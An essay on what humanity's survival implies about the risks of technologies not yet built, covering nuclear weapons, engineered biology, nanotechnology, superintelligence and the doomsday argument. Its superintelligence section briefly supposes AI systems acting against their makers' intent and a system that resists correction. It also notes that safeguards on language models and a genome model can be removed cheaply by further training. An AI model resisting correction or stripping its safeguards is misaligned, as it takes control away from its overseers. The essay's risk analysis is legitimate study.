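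## What past survival says about technologies not yet built

Geologists can count past eruptions because people and their ancestors lived through them, but a technology that nobody has built has caused no disasters to count. This changes what we can learn from our survival.

### Before anyone switches it on

Suppose engineers have designed a device that nobody has built yet. Either it is harmless, or it will kill everyone soon after someone first switches it on. Does knowing that our species has lasted 200,000 years help us work out which?

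In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{P(\text{lethal} \mid \text{survival})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{survival})} = \frac{P(\text{survival} \mid \text{lethal})}{P(\text{survival} \mid \text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{lethal})}{P(\text{harmless})}$$

A device that has not been built cannot have harmed anyone, so both hypotheses give our past the same probability. The first fraction on the right is therefore exactly one, and the odds do not change. An engineer who gave the lethal hypothesis 10% before considering history should still give it 10% afterward, and a colleague who started at 90% should stay there. With the yearly device of the first section, by contrast, each run we survived shifted the odds about two to one against the deadly version.

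A Martian who had watched the Earth throughout, and could have seen us die out, would learn just as little about the device, so this is not a selection effect. Some rules for self-locating evidence favor the hypothesis that the device is lethal, because fewer people would then live after us. This is the doomsday argument, which depends on our place among all humans rather than on our survival.

The result assumes that nobody could have built the device earlier. Suppose instead that it is so simple that, if it worked, there was an 80% chance somebody would have stumbled on it by now and killed us all. Our survival is then five times as likely if the device doesn't work as if it does. So our survival lets us learn something about dangers that are easy to stumble on, but hardly anything about those that need a laboratory that opened last year.

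### Reasoning from a class of technologies

Survival can also tell us about the new device indirectly, through what it suggests about how dangerous such technologies are in general. Suppose the world is either forgiving, with each powerful technology having a 1% chance of killing everyone, or harsh, with each having a 20% chance. If we consider the two equally likely at first, we should give the next powerful technology a 10.5% chance of killing everyone. Each time we build one and survive, we should think the harsh world less likely.

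| Powerful technologies already survived | Probability of the harsh world | Chance that the next one kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 45% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 11% | 3.0% |

Surviving ten technologies can reasonably make us less worried about the eleventh, but only if each of the ten was a real test. Steam engines, telephones and bicycles could not have killed everybody in either kind of world, so surviving them is no evidence about which kind we live in. If only one of the ten could have killed everybody, the second row applies, and the risk has fallen by just one percentage point.

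For past survival to be informative, the new technology must also resemble the old ones in whatever makes them dangerous. Years of safe flights by one type of aircraft are poor evidence that a rocket is safe. Suppose there is an even chance that the new technology differs in some important way, so that the past is no guide to it. Even after ten real tests, the risk is then about 6.8%, the average of 3.0% if the past is a guide and 10.5% if it isn't. If people tend to invent weak technologies before strong ones, the earlier technologies are also a biased sample, and they make the later ones look safer than they are.

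The same point applies to failed prophecies of the end of the world, which skeptics cite against modern warnings. These failures are evidence that the prophets were poor forecasters, even though nobody would have been around to record a correct prediction. Suppose people have made a hundred such prophecies over thousands of years, and each had a 10% chance of coming true. The chance that all of them would fail is about 1 in 38,000, so we can reject the idea that the prophets were even that good. Some people reply that the prophets may have been good forecasters and we were lucky, since we could never have observed the alternative. That objection is also behind the anthropic shadow, and it fails here for the reason Thomas gave: people can learn from an outcome even if it is the only one they could have survived.

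Skeptics still get less support from failed predictions than they want. A hundred failed prophecies are strong evidence against using scripture to date the apocalypse, but weak evidence against a virologist who warns about a particular pathogen. She uses a different method, and we should judge her by that method's record.

### Nuclear weapons from 1945 to 2026

Nuclear weapons are different because people have built them in large numbers and have lived with them since 1945. If we assume a constant yearly risk r that they will cause human extinction, the probability of surviving 81 years is (1 − r)⁸¹.

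| Yearly risk of extinction | Probability of surviving 81 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 5% | 1.6% |

Our survival is hard to reconcile with a risk of 5% a year, but not with a risk of 1% or 0.1%. The record favors 0.1% over 1% by only about two to one. If the three values seemed equally likely in 1945, the estimated risk for the coming year has fallen from 2% then to about 0.4% now.

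The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that avoids choosing a few values in advance. If something has happened s times on n occasions, the probability that it will happen on the next occasion is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2} = \frac{0+1}{81+2} \approx 1.2\%$$

The rule follows from a prior that treats every yearly risk between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Because the record contains no extinctions, the 1 in the numerator comes entirely from this prior. Other priors give quite different answers.

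| View of the yearly risk in 1945 | Risk for the first year | Risk for the next year, after 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 100% equally likely (Laplace) | 50% | 1.2% |
| Every tenfold range from one in a million to 100% equally likely | 7.2% | 0.14% |
| Laplace's view after 98 earlier years of survival | 1% | 0.55% |

Laplace's prior implies that in August 1945 humanity had a 50% chance of dying out within a year, which hardly anyone would have accepted. Surviving the 81 years since then lowers the estimate to 1.2%. But people who disagree about whether the risk is now 1.2% or 0.14% can't settle it by citing those 81 years, because both estimates already take them into account.

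It is also unclear whether the count should start in 1945. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) judges that by 1960 the great powers could plausibly threaten humanity's existence, but only if they spent a large share of the world's resources on it. Laplace's rule gives 1.5% if the count starts in 1960.

It is easier to learn whether a nuclear war has happened than whether one would end the species. Most such wars would probably leave survivors who knew what had happened, so the absence of nuclear attacks since Nagasaki is ordinary evidence about how likely nuclear war is, with hardly any selection effect. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Alexey Turchin (2022) objects that a war would destroy universities and leave fewer people to discuss the question. He compares three hypotheses, on which a nuclear war typically comes within 10, 100 or 1,000 years. If we read these as the times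 by which war has an even chance of happening, the probabilities of 75 years of peace are about 0.6%, 59% and 95%. The peace alone therefore favors the 1,000-year hypothesis. Turchin prefers the 100-year one because he would find it surprising to live so early in a thousand-year peace, which is also a doomsday argument.

### What close calls add

The nuclear record also includes near misses. In 1962 the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine near Cuba, and in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Nielsen credits each of them with stopping a full-scale nuclear exchange. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, adds that the leaders of the August 1991 coup at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's "nuclear briefcases".

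Experts disagree widely about how lucky we were to avoid nuclear war. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a set of near misses, that the superpowers had a less than even chance of avoiding it. President Kennedy thought afterward that the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to war had been between one in three and one in two. But the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that the probability of nuclear war was very low all along.

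Every close call is also a case in which war did not follow, so a longer list of close calls does not necessarily mean a higher risk. We could estimate the yearly risk by multiplying the yearly rate of close calls by the chance that one of them leads to war, using Laplace's rule for that chance.

| Close calls in 81 years | Chance that the next one leads to war | Yearly risk of war |
|---|---|---|
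| 3 | 1 in 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 1.0% |
| 30 | 1 in 32 | 1.2% |

A tenfold increase in the number of close calls raises the estimate by little more than half. The count alone is not very informative, because each crisis looks less dangerous as the number that ended well grows.

Knowing the details of a crisis is more useful than the count alone. If we learn that a launch depended on one officer's mood that day, we have reason to think the chance of war was high in that case. But our survival limits how many crises we can judge to have been this dangerous. If ten crises had each had a one-in-three chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten would have been 1.7%. We can easily believe Kennedy's odds for one crisis, but not for every incident on a long list, unless the evidence from each is very good.

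Nuclear weapons are one real test, but an unusual one, because making them takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom notes that only nine states have such weapons and that no other group is believed ever to have had one. If this scarcity is what kept us safe, then our survival is evidence that people can live with weapons that only a few governments can make, but not that they can live with weapons that anybody could make.

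### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. We haven't drawn one so far, but we couldn't uninvent it if we did.

Bostrom imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs only a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. In this world, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers the easy method. He cannot persuade his colleagues to stay silent without telling them why, and once he tells them, the secret spreads. Even if they keep the secret, students will eventually work it out for themselves. Governments can close physics departments and confiscate glass, but they cannot find every pane. A few people who want to destroy cities would be enough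 to destroy many of them.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone opposes, the world has no reliable way to solve global cooperation problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

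Bostrom says that we have avoided a black ball because "we have just been lucky." Another explanation is that black balls are rare or absent. Our survival is evidence for this, but it can show only that black balls are uncommon, not that we will never draw one. Suppose we have drawn 1,000 balls at random and none was black. If one ball in a hundred were black, the chance of this would be about 1 in 23,000, so we can rule that out. If one in a thousand were black, the chance would be 37%, so the result would not be surprising, but the next 1,000 draws would have a 63% chance of including a black ball.

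Bostrom's definition of devastation makes this evidence easier to use. An event that killed 15% of humanity would leave billions of people to record it, so our survival did not guarantee its absence from history. The evidence is weak because past inventions are not a random sample of possible technologies. What inventors can make depends on what they already understand, which is why nobody in 1800 could have invented the hydrogen bomb.

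Bostrom thinks the hypothetical easy bomb shows a different kind of luck, since nobody knew in 1933 how hard it would be to make a nuclear weapon. The 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo is better evidence, because the scientists were wrong. They predicted a yield of 6 megatons and were confident that it would be between 4 and 8. It was 15, because a form of lithium that they expected to do nothing contributed most of the energy. They had earlier calculated, correctly, that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom and Nielsen both consider it fortunate that the mistake was in the yield calculation instead of the one about the atmosphere.

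Castle Bravo, a non-fatal incident, bears on technologies nobody has built yet because it is evidence about a broad hypothesis, that physicists can reliably predict what happens in conditions nobody has created before. One bad failure is enough to rule out near-perfect reliability, and readers of future safety calculations should allow for that. The incident doesn't by itself make any particular danger, such as a burning atmosphere, more plausible.

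### A planet of magnesium sand

Bostrom's easy bomb requires laws of physics different from ours. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) sketches a vulnerable world with the same laws as ours. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and its deserts consist of magnesium grains, each with a thin, inert coat of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But if somebody makes a little oxygen and a strong enough spark, the magnesium ignites despite its coat. It burns so hot that it breaks down the surrounding carbon dioxide, which supplies more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the planet. Nielsen made only basic checks of the chemistry, so this is only an illustration.

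The inhabitants cannot learn from their long history whether the sand can burn, because their past would have been equally uneventful either way until a chemist first made oxygen. Since the sand has not already burned, they can infer that strong natural sparks are either rare or unable to light it, but not what a spark would do in a jar of oxygen. The possibility of a fire will seem absurd to them until they understand a good deal of chemistry, and by then they will be able to start one easily.

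Nielsen uses ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that turns ordinary water into more of itself, to show where survival arguments fail. People often argue that ice-nine must be impossible, because otherwise it would have formed by chance at some point in billions of years and we would not be here. Nielsen finds this reasonable up to a point, but there are exponentially many ways to arrange water molecules, and almost none of them have arisen by chance. Someone who understands water well could find the dangerous ones directly, and new weapons usually come from such directed searches. The same reply applies to the argument that an easy-to-make nuclear bomb must be impossible because nobody has set one off.

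It is hard to say how much anyone should believe in such worlds. Nielsen thinks the vulnerable world hypothesis is not testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all the technologies people might ever reach and the institutions they have at the time. But he thinks knowledge can make it more or less plausible, and that fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics, which nobody would have expected beforehand, make it more plausible. In his 2026 essay he prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is. That question suits the evidence better, since survival can change our estimate of how vulnerable the world is but can never show that the urn has no black ball.

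### Is the world more fragile than it looks?

Turchin goes further than Nielsen, arguing that survivors should expect to live in a fragile world, which small new actions could upset. He uses the term "anthropic fragility" for a situation in which a catastrophe is long overdue and has failed to happen only by chance. Some quantity has been building toward a threshold, like the pressure in a balloon, and humans are now pushing it further or disturbing it in ways that nature never did. They don't know where the threshold is, because no one survives on a planet that has crossed it.

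He explains this with an imaginary nuclear reactor in the Earth's core that has an even chance of exploding every 100 million years. The chance that it would go 4.5 billion years without exploding is about 1 in 35 trillion. A planet that has been this lucky still has an even chance of surviving another 100 million years, which is plenty of time for a civilization. But a probe sent to the core might set off the explosion at once.

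Turchin applies the idea mainly to the climate. Past warm periods suggest that the Earth could warm by at least 15°C before tipping into a state too hot for humans. He thinks survivors should distrust this figure and divide it by about ten, which would put the threshold as low as 1.5°C to 4.5°C above present temperatures.

Critics of the anthropic shadow can answer the first half of the argument by comparing Turchin's reactor with a quieter one. If the reactor had an even chance of exploding over 4.5 billion years, our survival would have had a probability of one-half. Our survival therefore favors this quiet reactor over Turchin's by about 18 trillion to one. On Thomas's account, survival counts as ordinary evidence, so we should conclude that the reactor is quiet or does not exist, rather than that we are standing on an overinflated balloon.

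Turchin responds to the version of this objection that relies on SIA by saying that fragile planets may be more numerous. Suppose 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of surviving, and ten planets are perfectly safe. About 100 of the fragile planets and all ten of the safe ones will have inhabitants, so a typical inhabitant lives on a fragile planet. The arithmetic is right, but it does not support a correction. Taking survival into account lowers an inhabitant's probability that her planet is fragile from 99.9% to 91%. She becomes less worried, as Thomas would expect, and is still worried only because she began by assuming that nearly all planets are fragile. If we had good astronomical evidence for that assumption, we should use it, but Turchin admits that there are no data on the shares of fragile and safe planets.

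Dividing by ten is also hard to justify. Turchin derives a shorter life expectancy for the planet from his model, then assumes that the planet's tolerance for disturbance shrinks in the same proportion. The reactor example doesn't require this, since a reactor that explodes at random, on average once every 100 million years, might not react to a probe at all.

New actions can still be dangerous in ways the past does not reveal, even without an anthropic shadow. This is true on the magnesium planet, although no catastrophe is overdue there. Turchin takes a real example from Kent, about using cosmic rays to show that colliders are safe. When a cosmic ray strikes the Earth, the products keep moving at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the products can be almost at rest and have more time to interact with the matter around them. Safety arguments based on cosmic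 rays have to account for this difference. We can trust the long natural record about disturbances that nature has made, but we need other evidence about disturbances it has not made.

### Engineered biology

Engineered biology has the richest record of the three technologies in the first section. Researchers have altered viruses for decades and used some of them in medicine. Nielsen mentions a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy and a treatment for melanoma, both made by slightly changing existing viruses. None of this work has caused a catastrophe on the scale people fear, which is good evidence that changes of this kind are usually survivable. It is weaker evidence about designing viruses nearly from scratch, perhaps with the help of AI, which Nielsen sees as the aim of much current research.

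The mousepox accident that Bostrom described in 2002 shows that dangerous surprises can happen in biology, as Castle Bravo showed for physics. But since the virus infected mice and stayed in the laboratory, the accident provides little evidence about whether an engineered pathogen could kill all humans.

Bostrom points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist organization al-Qaeda both sought biological and nuclear weapons, and would probably have used them. These groups were willing to kill on a vast scale but lacked the means. Bostrom imagines a technique that would let five semi-skilled people make, with a year's work, an agent capable of killing billions. He thinks that in present conditions civilization would probably last only a few years after the technique was discovered. Our survival alongside such groups depends on these weapons being difficult to make, and new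 tools are meant to make difficult tasks easier.

The Arc Institute trained an AI model called Evo 2 on roughly 128,000 genomes but left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. The model does very badly when asked to produce a human virus. Nielsen thinks somebody could easily undo this protection with further training, as researchers have already done with the safeguards of language models for a few hundred dollars. The model's poor performance therefore doesn't show what people will be able to do with later versions.

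The record of ordinary biology may not apply to mirror bacteria at all. Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that keep bacteria in check, work largely by recognizing molecular shapes. Some biologists fear that a mirror bacterium would go unrecognized and could then spread through people, animals and plants. But much of its food would also be the wrong shape, which might limit its spread.

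Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. Life has lasted nearly four billion years without them, but it could have done so whether they are harmless or lethal, so its survival is not evidence that they are safe. The fact that evolution never produced one is not evidence of safety either. A cell can't change over gradually, because a mixture of ordinary and mirror-image parts would not work together, so evolution had no easy route to one. Leaks of ordinary microbes from laboratories are evidence of how often containment fails, which matters because a mirror bacterium would also need to be contained. But they are not evidence of how it would behave outside. To predict that, researchers have to rely on what they know about immunity and nutrition, and on tests with single mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce themselves.

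We might not get a long series of warnings. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, Bostrom and van der Merwe imagine a journal publishing a new technique in synthetic biology and a blogger explaining two days later how anybody could use it for mass destruction. In that case, our record of survival would look reassuring until the week of the catastrophe.

### Molecular nanotechnology

In 2002, Bostrom ranked self-copying robots as the greatest danger. Nobody has built one, so there are no accidents to study. Some existing work in chemistry and materials is also called nanotechnology, but its products do not copy themselves in the environment. Decades of safe use of these materials are evidence about risks such as toxicity, not about machines that copy themselves.

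Life is the nearest thing we have to a record. Bacteria are tiny machines that copy themselves and feed on organic matter, and in billions of years none has turned the whole biosphere into copies of itself. Natural selection would have favored one that outcompeted all the others, so its absence is some evidence that such a bacterium is hard to reach by small steps from existing cells. But an engineer is not limited to small steps. A chain of only 100 parts, each of one of twenty kinds, has about 10¹³⁰ possible arrangements, and only a tiny fraction of them can ever have occurred in nature. Nielsen's point about ice-nine, that the length of a random search matters less than whether somebody understands where to look, applies here.

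Limits on bacteria that come from physics also apply to machines of any design. A machine needs energy and raw materials, and it can shed heat only so fast. These limits are a reason to doubt the most extreme scenarios, and that reason is equally strong however long humanity has survived.

### Superintelligence

By October 2026 nobody had built a superintelligence either. Some weaker AI systems have done things their makers did not intend, and the record of these incidents is growing. They are evidence about how often control fails and how quickly people notice. But in every case people could still shut the system down or repair the damage, so in the terms of the volcano model, we can use them to estimate how often eruptions happen but not whether anyone would survive one.

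The series of AI systems can be treated as the class in the earlier table, with each new model we survive counting as another test, if danger rises gradually with ability. Serious but survivable failures should then come before fatal ones. But if a system becomes deadly only once it can resist correction, all the weaker systems would be like the steam engines, and we would learn no more from surviving a hundred of them than from surviving one.

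A race between developers adds a danger beyond loss of control. Bostrom notes that the leader may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone less careful. The race for the atomic bomb is a precedent, and the people in it went ahead. Tegmark and Bostrom also include hostile robots that colonize space in their list of cosmic catastrophes. No such robots have reached the Earth, which puts an upper limit on how often other civilizations release them nearby, but we can't learn from this how a machine built here would treat us.

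Nielsen worries most that a superintelligence would find simple recipes for ruin, because it would discover unknown threats ten or a hundred times faster than we have. An estimate of risk per century, even if correct for our past, would then be misleading about the future. Suppose each dangerous discovery has a 1% chance of ending humanity and we have been making ten of them a century. Our chance of surviving a century is about 90%. If the risk per discovery stays the same, that chance falls to 37% at ten times the pace and to about 1 in 23,000 at a hundred times the pace.

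## The doomsday argument and the dangers it makes more likely

Our survival so far is weak evidence about a machine or a pathogen that nobody has made yet. The doomsday argument starts instead from the number of people born so far, commonly estimated at about 117 billion. If humanity settles the galaxy, those people will be a tiny fraction of everyone who ever lives, and we will have lived unusually early, whereas our position will be ordinary if humanity dies out within a few centuries. Supporters of the argument conclude that extinction is more likely than a study of the dangers alone would suggest, even if the danger is a technology that does not yet exist.

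### From birth rank to extinction

Brandon Carter devised the argument but did not publish it. According to *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, John Leslie worked only from rumors of Carter's reasoning when he wrote the version most people discuss. It has four premises.

1. You already have a probability for each possible total number of humans, based on what you know about wars, pathogens, asteroids and so on.
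2. You know roughly your birth rank, which is your place in the order of all human births. It is about 117 billion.
3. You should reason as if you were a random sample from all humans who will ever live. This is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with all humans as the reference class. If the total is N, you had a chance of 1/N of having any particular rank up to N.
4. The fact that you exist at all does not favor a larger total.

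Suppose the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. At about 140 million births a year, we would reach the smaller total in roughly 600 years. Suppose also that, after studying the dangers, you give the smaller total a probability of 10%. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{200 billion} \mid \text{your rank}) = \frac{0.1 \times \frac{1}{200\text{ billion}}}{0.1 \times \frac{1}{200\text{ billion}} + 0.9 \times \frac{1}{200\text{ trillion}}} \approx 99.1\%$$

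The exact rank doesn't matter, since any rank below 200 billion is a thousand times as likely on the smaller total.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) replaces the fourth premise. Under it, you weight the probability of each total by the number of people it contains, before you consider your rank. The smaller total then starts with a probability of about 0.01% instead of 10%. Learning your rank then multiplies its odds by a thousand, which brings the probability back to exactly 10%.

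| Prior probability of the smaller total | After learning your rank, SSA alone | After learning your rank, SSA with SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 91% | 1% |
| 10% | 99.1% | 10% |

Even if all four premises are true, the argument only shifts your existing estimate. Someone who is sure humanity will not end early has no reason to change her mind, and someone who gives it one chance in a million should raise that only to one in a thousand. The size of the shift also depends on the larger total. If that total were 400 billion instead of 200 trillion, your rank would only double the odds of an early end, raising a 10% probability to 18%.

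### A risk of 0.2% a year

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, seems to get a number without first estimating any particular danger. He puts the risk of global catastrophe at more than 0.2% a year, and the chance that humanity will not see out this century at 13%. If r people have been born so far, his formula for the chance that humanity ends before another B births is

$$P(\text{end within } B \text{ more births}) = \frac{B}{r + B}$$

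The chance reaches one-half when the number of people born from now on equals the number born so far, which will take about 700 years at the present birth rate.

Simpson takes r to be about 100 billion, give or take a factor of three, and assumes that births continue at 140 million a year. He also assumes that the sizes of civilizations follow a Pareto distribution, in which small ones are common and huge ones rare, as with cities. He doesn't know how quickly civilizations become rarer as size increases, or how small the smallest one is, so he averages over the possibilities, treating the smallest size as equally likely to fall in any tenfold range.

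These assumptions about size are his prior. The astronomer Brian Lacki reaches the same formula in *The Noonday Argument* (2021) by treating every tenfold range of humanity's total population as equally likely and then applying SSA. Someone who had studied the actual dangers and reached a different prior should get a different answer. The result also depends on the demographic figures. With exactly 117 billion past births, the formula gives about 0.12% for the coming year. The formula limits births rather than years, so if people lived much longer and had fewer children, humanity could last far longer with the same total number of births.

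The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's version seems even simpler. He would say with 95% confidence that we are not in the first or last 2.5% of all human births. If 117 billion people have been born so far, this puts the number of future births between 3 billion and about 4.6 trillion. Lacki answers with a parable about a teacher who has also learned from Copernicus that we are not special. The teacher reasons that we cannot be at the exact center of history, and concludes with 95% confidence that the number of people still to be born is not between roughly 100 billion and 120 billion, though it could be zero or countless trillions.

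If our rank really is random, the teacher's interval is as valid as Gott's. Yet it excludes the median forecast from Simpson's calculation. So the doomsday argument cannot rest on the feeling that it would be strange to live near the beginning of history. Lacki attributes the argument's force to the factor 1/N in the third premise, which counts against every large population, whatever our rank in it.

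### Who counts as one of us

The third premise requires a decision about who belongs in the reference class, and Neal considers this the argument's biggest problem. Perhaps the class should include extinct species of the genus *Homo*, or descendants with computers in their brains. Choices like these could easily change the result by a factor of ten. If people settle the galaxy only after getting such implants, and people with implants don't count, the argument gives no reason to doubt that they will settle it. Neal thinks it is ridiculous that an ethical judgment about who is human would affect a forecast about space travel.

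He also asks why the class should consist of individuals. It could instead consist of intellectual communities. There were many of these in the past, but thanks to modern communications there is only one today. There would be many again if civilization collapsed, whereas a civilization spread across the galaxy would probably stay in touch and remain one community. With this class, the argument favors a long future.

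Simpson replies that different reference classes answer different questions. He was born at about 56 degrees north, and the number of Scots born south of him is a reasonable estimate of the number born north of him. The same is true of Europeans, and the two estimates don't conflict. He warns only against choosing a class after looking at the data, such as everyone born since the invention of nuclear weapons, because a recent starting point always makes the end look close.

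This answers the charge of contradiction, but it makes the conclusion less alarming. If the reference class is people without implants, a small total could mean that everybody died, got implants, or was replaced by other kinds of mind.

Neal's more troubling cases apply the same reasoning where hardly anyone would accept it. In one, a woman lives in a Himalayan village of about 100 people, which visitors have told her is the highest in the world. She thinks the world's population is equally likely to be a few million or a few billion. Under SSA, she is a thousand times as likely to be among the highest 100 people if the population is a few million, so she should be almost certain that the smaller figure is right. Simpson replies to such examples that every statistical method fails for some people, and that this one fails for those at the extremes. But the woman knows that some village must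 be the highest whatever the population, and that its inhabitants would have the same evidence she has. Similarly, someone has to be the 117-billionth human whether human history is long or short.

Lacki applies SSA to the existence of other people. Suppose you give a probability of one in a billion to solipsism, the idea that you are the only conscious being. If solipsism is true, you were certain to be the only observer. If about 100 billion other people are or were real, your chance of being you was one in 100 billion. SSA therefore raises the probability of solipsism from one in a billion to 99%.

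Lacki himself offers a reply, dividing solipsism into more specific hypotheses about what the lone mind imagines, such as being the first human or the trillionth. If it could just as easily have imagined any of 100 billion lives, it was no more likely to imagine yours than you were to have that life in a real population of 100 billion, so your having it doesn't favor solipsism. A defender of SSA can accept this reply, so the objection doesn't refute SSA, but she has to give up the doomsday argument's treatment of observers as interchangeable.

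### Whether your existence is evidence

The most common reply to the argument is to reject the fourth premise and accept SIA, as the philosopher Dennis Dieks first proposed. Neal has an example that supports this kind of reasoning without any strange science. A sailor visits two ports, and a woman in each wants to have a child with him. He tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he will have a child with each woman, and if it lands heads, he will have one only with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook he has not read. You are his child and know all this, but you have not seen the guidebook or heard whether he had another child. How likely is it that you are his only child?

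Your mother was certain to have you if the coin landed tails, but had only a one-half chance of having you if it landed heads. The probability that you are the only child is therefore one-third, so your birth is evidence for the larger family. If you then look in the guidebook and find that your city comes first, the probability rises to one-half, because you would have been born either way. In the doomsday calculation, SIA favors a larger population, just as your birth favors the larger family, and your low rank cancels that effect, just as the guidebook does here.

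Bostrom's main objection to SIA is that it makes a theory with a trillion times as many observers as its rival a trillion times more likely. In his example, which he calls the presumptuous philosopher, a philosopher tells physicists not to bother with an experiment that would decide between two such theories (quoted in Gerig 2012, *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*).

The physicist Ken Olum, who defends SIA, gave an example that makes the problem worse. In it, a crank believes that every planet has $10^{10^{100}}$ copies on other planes of existence. Unless the prior probability of this theory is less than one in $10^{10^{100}}$, SIA makes it nearly certain. Olum suggests that we might reasonably treat a theory as less likely in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes, which would cancel the advantage SIA gives to larger universes. But this looks like a correction chosen to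 give the desired answer.

Gerig thinks that those who reject SIA are presumptuous too. He imagines that we find traces of a vast, extinct alien civilization, and that two equally plausible theories differ by a factor of a trillion in how many aliens there were. Someone who accepts SSA without SIA, and includes the aliens in her reference class, must consider the theory with fewer aliens about a trillion times more likely, because under the other theory she would probably have been an alien. She too would tell the scientists not to bother with their experiment. If she accepted SIA, the extra aliens would make no difference, because none of them could have had her evidence.

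Rejecting SIA therefore does not protect against extreme confidence about places nobody has seen. The doomsday argument itself moves someone from even odds to thousand-to-one odds about the distant future without any new evidence about it.

Neal's alternative from the first section, full non-indexical conditioning, compares hypotheses only by how probable they make it that someone exists with exactly your memories. Those memories include whatever you have read about the number of past births. Anyone with those memories would live among the first 200 billion humans, who exist in both the short and the long history. Such a person is therefore equally likely to exist on both hypotheses, and the 10% does not change. Neal recommends the method for universes small enough that they are unlikely to contain several people with exactly the same memories, so a defender of the doomsday argument can still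 look for support in an infinite universe.

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, reaches a similar answer from the principle that credences should normally match known chances. Suppose a physical process has a 10% chance of ending humanity after 200 billion births. Someone who knows this, and knows that she lives before that point, would normally have a 10% credence in the early end, but the doomsday argument raises it to 99%. A defender of the higher figure could reply that credence has to match chance only for a person who has no idea who or when she is. Thomas rejects this because, as in the case of Jacob's coin, people who reason about chances already know who they are.

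His version of the principle has consequences like those of SIA, but they depend on chances. By itself, it gives a physicist no reason to prefer the theory with more observers, since nobody supposes that a coin toss decided which theory is true. This makes it a better reply to the doomsday argument than SIA when we know the chance of extinction, but we don't know that chance for new technologies.

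A related argument in Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* (2019) may survive these replies. It considers people's importance instead of their birth rank. If humanity has a long future, people alive at this apparent turning point could be among the most important who will ever live. It seems very unlikely in advance that we would be among them, which is a reason to doubt that humanity has a long future. Mogensen argues that this version avoids the original's crucial flaw, but that we don't have to accept its conclusion.

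### Dangers that every civilization meets

When the chance of extinction is unknown, we are uncertain both about how often civilizations like ours die early and about whether ours will be one of them. A prison example in *How to Select Observers* (Garisto, 2020) helps separate these uncertainties. One cellblock has two cells and another has six. A prisoner who learns only that she is in a cell numbered 2 should think the two blocks equally likely, since each has one such cell. But if a warden picks a block at random, then picks a prisoner from it, and that prisoner is in cell 2, the smaller block is three times as likely as the larger one, because the chance of picking cell 2 is one-half in the small block and one-sixth in the large one.

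The prisoner's case resembles a universe that contains both short-lived and long-lived civilizations. Both kinds have early members, so being one of them is no evidence about which kind of civilization you are in. The warden's case resembles a choice between rival laws of nature, only one of which is real. Garisto thinks a doomsday effect requires somewhat unreasonable assumptions, but the contrast between the two cases explains why others accept the effect for laws of nature and not for individual civilizations.

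Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, developed this idea into what they call universal doomsday. According to the theory of inflation, the early universe expanded extremely fast, and space is infinite and contains infinitely many civilizations. Some die early and others grow huge. If we are a random sample from all their members, our chance of being in a short-lived civilization equals the fraction of civilizations that are short-lived, so ours is no more likely to die early than any other. But we don't know that fraction, and our early position is much less surprising if nearly all civilizations die young.

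Suppose every civilization discovers a certain technology after 200 billion births. The technology destroys 90% of civilizations under a deadly law of nature and 10% under a mild one. Civilizations that survive reach 200 trillion births. The two laws seem equally likely at first.

| | Deadly law | Mild law |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people per civilization | 20.2 trillion | 180 trillion |
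| Share of all people who are in their civilization's first 200 billion | 0.99% | 0.11% |
| Probability before considering our rank | 50% | 50% |
| Probability after considering our rank, SSA alone | 90% | 10% |

Our own chance of dying from the technology rises from 50% to 82%.

A rivalry between two countries on Earth might have a known 20% chance of ending in a war that kills everyone. Among all civilizations with exactly this rivalry, a fifth will die and the rest will survive. They all have the same number of early members, so someone in our position should still put the risk at 20%. If ours were the only civilization that ever existed, SSA alone would raise that 20% to 99.6%. The distinction between universal and local dangers therefore holds only if there are many civilizations.

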